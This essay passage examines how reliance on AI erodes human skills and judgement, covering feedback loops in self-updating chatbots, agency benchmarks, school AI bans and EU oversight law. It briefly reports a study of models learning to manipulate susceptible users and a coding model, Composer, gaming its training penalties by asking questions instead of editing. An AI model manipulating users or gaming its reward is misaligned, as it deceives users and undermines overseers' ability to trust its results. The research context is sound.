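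One person can resume mental arithmetic alone, but changing a norm back usually takes many people. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) gives older examples of arrangements that are hard to replace once other things depend on them, such as railway gauges and the QWERTY keyboard. Such arrangements can sometimes be changed. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, but all its drivers had to switch together.

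In conversations that Sharma and colleagues classified as showing severe reliance on Claude, some users asked whether to shower or eat first, and some worried about reaching their message limit. If a company retrains a chatbot on such users' reactions, the chatbot learns from people who have mostly stopped judging its advice.

Dependent users can also resist an update. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, many users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 13 per cent described practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, and 27 per cent described emotional attachment. Protesters are not typical users, but they can influence a company. According to Fortune (2026), users saved the model once before OpenAI scheduled its retirement for 13 February 2026. By then only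 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) warns that companies may try to avoid such a backlash by keeping old models for too long, even ones with known safety problems. Dependence can therefore turn an updating system into a fixed one. This would slow any drift caused by updates but increase the risk of stagnation.

### How dependent users could strengthen the loop

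A system that learns from its users needs some of them to recognise its mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 people the same wrong answer, and 40 of them notice and complain. A few years later, after most people have stopped practising the skill needed to spot the error, it gives another 100 people that answer and only 5 complain. The share of apparently satisfied users has risen from 60 to 95 per cent, and a company that trained the chatbot on these reactions would treat the mistake as nearly harmless.

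Something similar can happen within one conversation, even if nobody retrains the chatbot. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which people ranked items by their usefulness for survival and then consulted an assistant. Their first rankings included an average of 2.2 items that did not belong. The more of these items people had included, the more such items the assistant tended to recommend. A chatbot may therefore repeat people's mistaken ideas back to them as advice.

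Greater trust could also push users past the lock-in threshold that Qiu and colleagues derived, where the number of users, times the weight the AI gives each user's beliefs, times users' trust in the AI, equals 1. Suppose there are 100 users and the AI's weight is 0.05:

| Users' trust in the AI | Calculation | Product | Old evidence after each trip through the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.5 | Loses half its weight |
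| 0.2 | 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 1.0 | Keeps its weight |
| 0.3 | 100 × 0.05 × 0.3 | 1.5 | Gains half its weight again |

If users' trust rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the product rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and crosses the threshold, even though the AI has not changed. This example illustrates a simplified model and is not a forecast. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real chatbot, and people can depend on a system without trusting it much, just as someone may depend on the only bus to work.

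The calculation may be too reassuring because, in the model, everyone keeps taking their own measurements however much they trust the AI. Dependent people might stop, leaving little new evidence to correct an early mistake even if the product stayed below 1.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a model of this second problem. When people work something out for themselves, they also add to a stock of knowledge that everyone can use, including AI developers. Good AI advice gives people less reason to make this effort, so the shared stock shrinks and the AI's advice eventually gets worse. The stock collapses only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. Curiosity, professional standards or an employer's rules could prevent a collapse by keeping enough people working things out for themselves.

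### How a system could learn to encourage reliance

Companies have commercial reasons to want people to come back. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company's goal is not to hold people's attention, but that it does track whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success. But return rates don't show whether people come back because the chatbot is helpful or because they can no longer manage without it.

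Training on approval could also affect a few users much more than the rest. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes experiments with simulated users. Even when only a very small share of them gave feedback that rewarded harmful behaviour, a model could learn to manipulate specifically those users. If the users who are easiest to manipulate are also the most dependent, average ratings could hide the harm.

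Approval does not have to produce this result. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model of the kind that companies use in training, which they had trained to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used AI to write 360 prompts that invited a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and scored the answers with the model. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not raise the share of disempowering answers much, as choosing by raw user ratings might, but it did not lower it much either.

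A programming tool is a clearer counterexample. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, has a model that suggests code as people type. It trained a new version on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Programmers can accept bad code, so this does not prove that the suggestions were better, but training a system on approval evidently need not make it promote ever more use.

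### When updating helps

A self-updating system can correct errors that people who depend on it would miss. The accounting program's maker kept up with tax law after the accountants had stopped. A system that learned from the tax office's corrections might have kept up without needing its maker to update it or the accountants to spot errors.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how quickly such learning can work. Cursor collects programmers' reactions to its Composer model, retrains it, tests the new version and releases it, as often as every five hours. In one comparison, this raised the share of Composer's edits that stayed in people's code by about 2 per cent and reduced dissatisfied replies by about 3 per cent.

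At one point, Composer also learned to avoid penalties by asking programmers questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because people with work to finish are less forgiving. That protection would weaken if users could no longer judge the work. In this case, though, the company discovered the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, a check that does not depend on users' skill.

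Programs suit this kind of learning because someone can run the code and see whether it works. Checkable results and direct measurements also weaken the loop. In the calculation above, if they led the AI to cut the weight it gave each user's beliefs from 0.05 to 0.03, the product would fall from 1.5 to 0.9, below the threshold, even if users' trust stayed at 0.3.

Developers might also train AI to recognise repeated evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests models trained to give less weight to reports that repeat earlier ones. The researchers simulated three rounds in which the AI's report came back through one to three people who added no new evidence, with more repetition when the AI was more confident. The training reduced drift and related errors by 65 to 77 per cent in one family of models and by 79 to 91 per cent in another. However, the people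 were simulated with a formula, and in real conversations it is rarely clear where a belief came from.

Asking users for corrections may also help by keeping them alert. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) found that when questions had a correct answer, people who gave feedback to a system trusted it less, whether or not it improved. But lower trust could lead them to ignore a system that had become better than they were.

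### Which concern should come first?

There is a strong case for prioritising dependence because it can develop around any good system. A law that stopped companies from training on their users' behaviour would not have helped the accountants. Skilled users are also more likely to notice a harmful update, so keeping people in practice offers some protection against both problems.

One reason to treat self-updating systems as the greater concern is that they can affect even people who delegate nothing, and one company can change a system for hundreds of millions of users before any school or profession has time to respond. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that the original state may be impossible to recover. Developers can keep old human writing and filter out machine-made text, but new human writing will still come from people whom AI has influenced. Even someone who accepts comfortable dependence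 has reason to worry about this feedback loop, because people's contentment is less reassuring if the system taught them to be content.

Which concern should take priority probably depends on the kind of decision. In accounting, medicine or flying, people will often notice a bad result, and the pressing question is whether anyone still has the skill to take over. Taste, manners and politics have no comparable check for wrong answers, so a slow drift could go unnoticed for years even among people who had lost no skill. The feedback loop seems the greater danger in those areas.

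### Experiments that would separate them

It is hard to tell from ordinary use whether the people or the system changed. For example, Sharma and colleagues reported that potentially disempowering conversations increased faster after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released two new models. But the increase was gradual, without the sudden jump that a new model alone might cause, so changes in the users probably contributed too.

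A better test would randomly assign many separate groups of people to one of four conditions for a year or more:

1. no AI for the tasks being studied
2. a frozen model that never changes
3. a model that regularly learns from its own group
4. a model that learns equally often, but from a different group

Researchers would regularly test everyone's skills without AI and record their opinions and choices. The last condition matters because updates can make a model more capable as well as more like its users. Both updating models would improve, but only one would learn from the people it had influenced.

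| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Skills fall about equally with all three kinds of AI | Reliance itself weakens skills, with or without updates |
| Skills fall more with both updating models than with the frozen one | Better or more appealing models lead people to practise less |
| Opinions drift further only when a model learns from its own group | The feedback loop is changing people |
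| Opinions shift equally with all three kinds of AI | AI influences people, but the loop adds little |

The experiment would need separate groups, each with its own copy of the model, because chance changes in a shared model affect everyone who uses it. One group might drift by chance, as groups did in the MusicLab experiment. Researchers would also have to record how much people used each model, since people might stop using a frozen one as it became outdated. At the end, researchers could withdraw the AI and test people again over several months to see whether lost skills returned.

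Such a study would be expensive, but AI companies already have the users and can give them different versions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno propose ways to measure when people go from consulting a system to delegating decisions to it. These include checking whether people follow advice that conflicts with their earlier view, seek a second opinion or can justify the decision in their own words.

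A smaller experiment could test whether dependent users are worse at training AI. Two groups of people would rate an AI's answers, but people in the first group would answer each question themselves before seeing the AI's answer, and learn afterwards which answer was right. Researchers would then train two identical models, one on each group's ratings, and compare them on new questions with known answers. If the model trained on the first group's ratings made fewer mistakes, that would support the idea that dependence weakens the correction of AI. If the two models did equally well, the link between the concerns would look weaker, at least for questions whose answers can be checked.

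## What could keep people able and willing to decide?

The long-run scenarios depend on a chain of claims, and a single measure that made one of those claims false would show that the scenarios aren't inevitable, provided people adopted it and kept it up. Since few people want AI to give worse advice, most proposals accept the first claim and try to change how people delegate, how much they practise, or how easily a society could recover a lost skill.

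### Assistants that hold back

The third claim is that delegation weakens skill. An assistant could prevent this by leaving part of the work to its user. The best evidence for giving hints before answers is the Turkish school trial, in which hints prevented the harm that a plain chatbot did to exam results. But the hints produced no extra learning, and teachers had to prepare them.

A system can also prompt users for their own judgement before it shows its advice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this "pre-commitment" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. It guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and leaves a record of how often users' judgements differed from the system's advice.

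In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to get people to think before accepting an AI's advice. Participants chose ingredients to replace in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These groups accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw it immediately with an explanation. But participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. The experiment measured decisions in one sitting, so it can't show whether the designs help people keep their skills over time.

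Deciding first also takes nearly as long as deciding without an assistant, so it makes most sense for high-stakes decisions and for skills that someone will need again.

### Testing whether assistants support agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 language models behaved in ways that help people direct their own lives. For each of six behaviours, GPT-4.1 wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another OpenAI model, o3, marked the replies, starting from ten points and subtracting some for each fault.

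| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information that the user left out | 24% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a learner without giving the answer | 34% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39% |
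| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement in the user's message | 40% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value that the user holds | 42% |

In one test of learning, an imaginary statistics student asked for help understanding why a measure kept falling, but didn't want a direct explanation. One model explained it anyway and scored 0. Another asked what the measure was designed to penalise, suggested a small experiment and scored 10. The average score was low even though the learners in the test had asked for guidance instead of answers, so many models failed even users who wanted to do the thinking.

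The results also show that developers can change these behaviours. Twelve older models scored below 10 per cent for asking clarifying questions, while four of the newest scored between 62 and 81 per cent. Support for agency can also decline. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored around 90 per cent for maintaining social boundaries, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13 per cent. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

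People disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people rated 900 of the replies, an individual's ratings agreed weakly with the average of the others (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). The AI judge's ratings agreed more closely with the human average (0.58). Some of the standards are also debatable, since an experienced user may prefer an immediate answer based on a reasonable guess to a clarifying question.

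Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as a target. The tests cover single replies to invented users, and a model could learn to pass them without helping anyone. The more recent ratings of disempowerment by Sharma and colleagues are better in one respect, because they use real conversations. Neither measure covers a long enough period to show whether people can still decide alone.

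### Limits on changing what people want

Hints and questions mainly protect people's skills, and do less to stop a system from changing their tastes or aims. In AI research, "alignment" usually means making a system act on people's preferences, as if these were fixed. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that preferences have layers, from momentary urges to lasting values, and that people partly form them through the tools they use. They therefore want to govern how AI changes preferences.

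In their mathematical model, a person's preferences and beliefs change at every step, depending on what the AI does and how its designers present it. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five constraints:

- *Inner coherence:* the AI should not set the layers against each other, for example by feeding an urge to watch videos in someone who wants to finish a degree.
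- *Reflective endorsement:* people who look back at the end should not wish that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence:* preferences should not move too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- *Epistemic integrity:* factual errors that shape preferences should not grow, on average.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty:* the less certain the AI is about what someone wants, the more it should keep that person's options open.

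For bounded influence, let Δ(*t*) be the gap at step *t* between the person's expected preferences with the AI and with some baseline, such as a plain feed or a human tutor. The AI must satisfy

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step

Suppose a viewer's appetite for short videos, on a scale from 0 to 100, would stay at 50 with a plain feed but rises to 53, 56 and 59 over three months with a recommender. The gaps are 3, 6 and 9, which add up to 18. If *B*, the limit on the total, is 20 and δ is 8, the recommender stays within *B* but exceeds δ in the third month.

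Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits only the size of the gap, so it would allow a jump of 8 in a single day. The total also counts a lasting change again at every step, so someone who came to love jazz and never stopped would eventually use up any budget. A better formula could fix both problems.

Deciding which changes are acceptable is harder. The reflective endorsement constraint relies on the person's final preferences, which the AI may have shaped. The Whispering Earring would have met it easily, since none of its wearers regretted obeying the earring. The other constraints might catch such a case, but only if someone chose a sensible baseline and strict enough limits. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that leaving people alone is a poor baseline for addiction, where protecting someone's agency may require changing what they want.

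If it worked, the proposal would protect people's wish to decide as well as their ability to, and it would restrain self-updating systems. Developers could also use it in training, for example by rewarding a tutoring system for how well students work alone a month later instead of for their approval today. But such training would require repeated tests of users, and the proposal's constraints would require detailed estimates of what each person wants and believes, which would seriously reduce their privacy. The proposal is purely theoretical.

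### Practice without the system

Required practice could make the third claim false, and also the fourth, that the decline does not correct itself. The aviation industry has tried this the longest. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert about an increase in manual flying errors. The agency warned that constant use of automatic systems does not maintain pilots' skills, and it encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low.

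In July of that year, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too low and too slowly and hit a seawall. Three passengers died. American investigators found that the airline had discouraged manual flying on normal flights and that more practice would probably have helped the pilot notice and correct the problem.

The FAA's alert was only advice, and in 2016 government auditors found that the agency did not know how often airline pilots flew by hand. Since 2019, however, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to recover from stalls and to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings. No trial shows how many accidents this training has prevented. Practice should probably also cover the mental tasks that computers usually handle, because pilots in the simulator study by Casner and colleagues had more trouble with those than with hand flying.

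The skill model described earlier gives a rough idea of what practice costs. Suppose a system of quality 0.8 makes every decision that people do not make themselves:

| What people do | Their skill | Average quality of real decisions | Quality if the system disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a tenth of real decisions | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Make a quarter | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Make half | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
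| Make none, but practise half as many in a simulator | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Practising without AI on real decisions makes those decisions worse. If a clinic switched off its AI one day in ten to keep staff in practice, it would miss about seven more cancers at screening for every 1,000 women with cancer, based on the detection rates in the Swedish screening trial. The women whose cancers were missed would have good reason to object.

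Simulated practice avoids this harm. Radiologists could read old mammograms whose outcomes are known and learn immediately what they had missed. They could also judge new images before seeing the AI's marks, which would keep the AI's help but save less time. The model assumes that simulated practice teaches as much as real work. That is plausible for reading images, but less so for running a company or advising a grieving client.

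### The school bans

Young people need to learn skills before they can maintain them. On 2 September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced limits on students' use of generative AI. New York's one-year moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children up to eighth grade (about age 14), according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Los Angeles stopped students of all ages from using generative AI on the district's devices. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) puts the number of students affected in Los Angeles at about 378,000.

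New York's reasons include the third claim in the chain. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* warns that generative AI makes it easier for students to skip thinking they need to do themselves. High-school students will take two 45-minute lessons on AI, and up to 50,000 can join trials of five approved tools. One is a mathematics tool that coaches students step by step and prompts them to explain their reasoning. They can use it for at most 20 minutes a week.

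The bans will be hard to enforce. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, points out that Google's search page shows AI summaries by default. Los Angeles told students not to interact with them, but students cannot easily "unsee" an answer. Neither district controls a child's own phone at home, where much of the copying in the Chinese homework study probably took place. Both districts had also banned ChatGPT around the start of 2023, then moved towards allowing it within months.

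Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, argues that restrictions are still worthwhile because they can push companies to remove harmful features. *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Google now plans to give schools a switch that turns AI on or off, although this does not prove that restrictions were the cause.

A ban can also deprive children of useful help. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) quotes Jean-Claude Brizard, the head of an education non-profit, who expects better-off children to learn to use AI at home while poor children fall behind. New York exempts technology needed by students who have disabilities or are learning English.

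The bans have no results yet. An advisory group will report to New York's schools in April 2027, but because the ban applies to all the younger children at once, the city cannot compare similar pupils with and without AI. The parents and teachers who campaigned for the bans had clearly not lost the wish to decide, since they organised against a convenient technology and changed the policy of two very large institutions.

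### Laws that require a person

European law tries to limit the delegation of decisions to machines. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank's automatic refusal of a loan is a typical example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

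The word "solely" could let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. European regulators have said that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

Article 22 has applied since 2018, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, did not change it. In November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed new wording for the article that would make it easier for companies to use its exception for contracts.

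Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, choose to disregard it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a suggestion because it comes from a machine.

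As of December 2026, this duty is not yet in force. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty was delayed partly because the standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would follow. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands excessive, argues that the amendment mainly bought time.

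These laws protect the people affected by decisions, and any benefit to the decision-makers' skills is incidental. They also cover only certain decisions, and neither Article 22 nor Article 14 would stop someone from letting a chatbot choose their career.

### Whether the reviewer really decides

A legal duty to involve a person is of little use if that person approves everything. Suppose the benefits office described earlier keeps five of its 50 clerks, and the law requires them to review all 500 decisions the AI makes each day. Each clerk must then review 100 claims in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than five minutes per claim, compared with 48 minutes when 50 clerks shared the work. That is rarely enough time to find a reason to overrule the AI, even though the clerks have the authority to do so.

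Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this problem worse. An agent may take dozens of steps, and its user has to pursue a goal, follow the agent's work and judge whether each step is safe, often while answering repeated requests for permission. People then develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced programmers trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests.

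One position paper summarises its position as "oversight degrades the overseer". It presents no new data, and evidence that capable adults lose skills this way remains thin. But the argument about fatigue does not depend on lost skill, because a tired expert can miss an error she would easily have found when rested.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because users must authorise a series of actions as they happen rather than judge a document. They also think better explanations would help but not be enough, because people seldom examine explanations closely and may trust a system more just because it provides them.

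Employers can plant errors to measure whether reviewers are attentive. Suppose a manager hides 20 false decisions in a week's work and the reviewer finds five of them, or a quarter. If the reviewer also finds ten real errors, there were probably about 40 real errors, of which 30 got through. The estimate is fair only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, and the manager must remove them before they harm anyone. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes.

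They also suggest breaks, rotating staff between tasks, regular work without AI, and separating reviewers from anyone who benefits from approval. An employer who adopted all of these measures would save less money by using AI. In some cases, nobody can review the system's work at the speed it runs, so the employer should either slow it down or stop claiming that a person decides.

### Friction and competition

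All these measures require effort that people could avoid. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that many will resent it, and a company whose assistant asks questions may lose customers to a competitor whose assistant just gives answers.

But people's tolerance for effort depends partly on what they gain from it. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, payment and immediate feedback roughly doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice. An employer that rewards reviewers for finding errors, rather than for finishing more cases, could expect them to take more care. Mitchell and colleagues also propose letting users choose whether and when to see an AI's advice, which would help people who want to think first without making everyone else do the same.

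Competition is a more serious obstacle. Suppose an accounting firm has its staff work through cases without AI for half a day each month. This takes about 2.5 per cent of their working time, which a rival could save by skipping the practice. The firm might recover the cost if its software failed or its supplier raised prices, but it could lose clients to the rival long before then.

A rule that applied to every firm would remove the rival's advantage, as it does among airlines, but such rules are easiest to write for professions that already have licences, recognised skills and tests. A regulator would have much less clear grounds for deciding what people should practise to be able to choose a career or judge a political argument for themselves. Large buyers can sometimes set requirements that a regulator cannot. New York told suppliers to turn off the generative AI in about 38 educational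 products or lose their place in its schools, so a supplier that complies gains an advantage over one that refuses.
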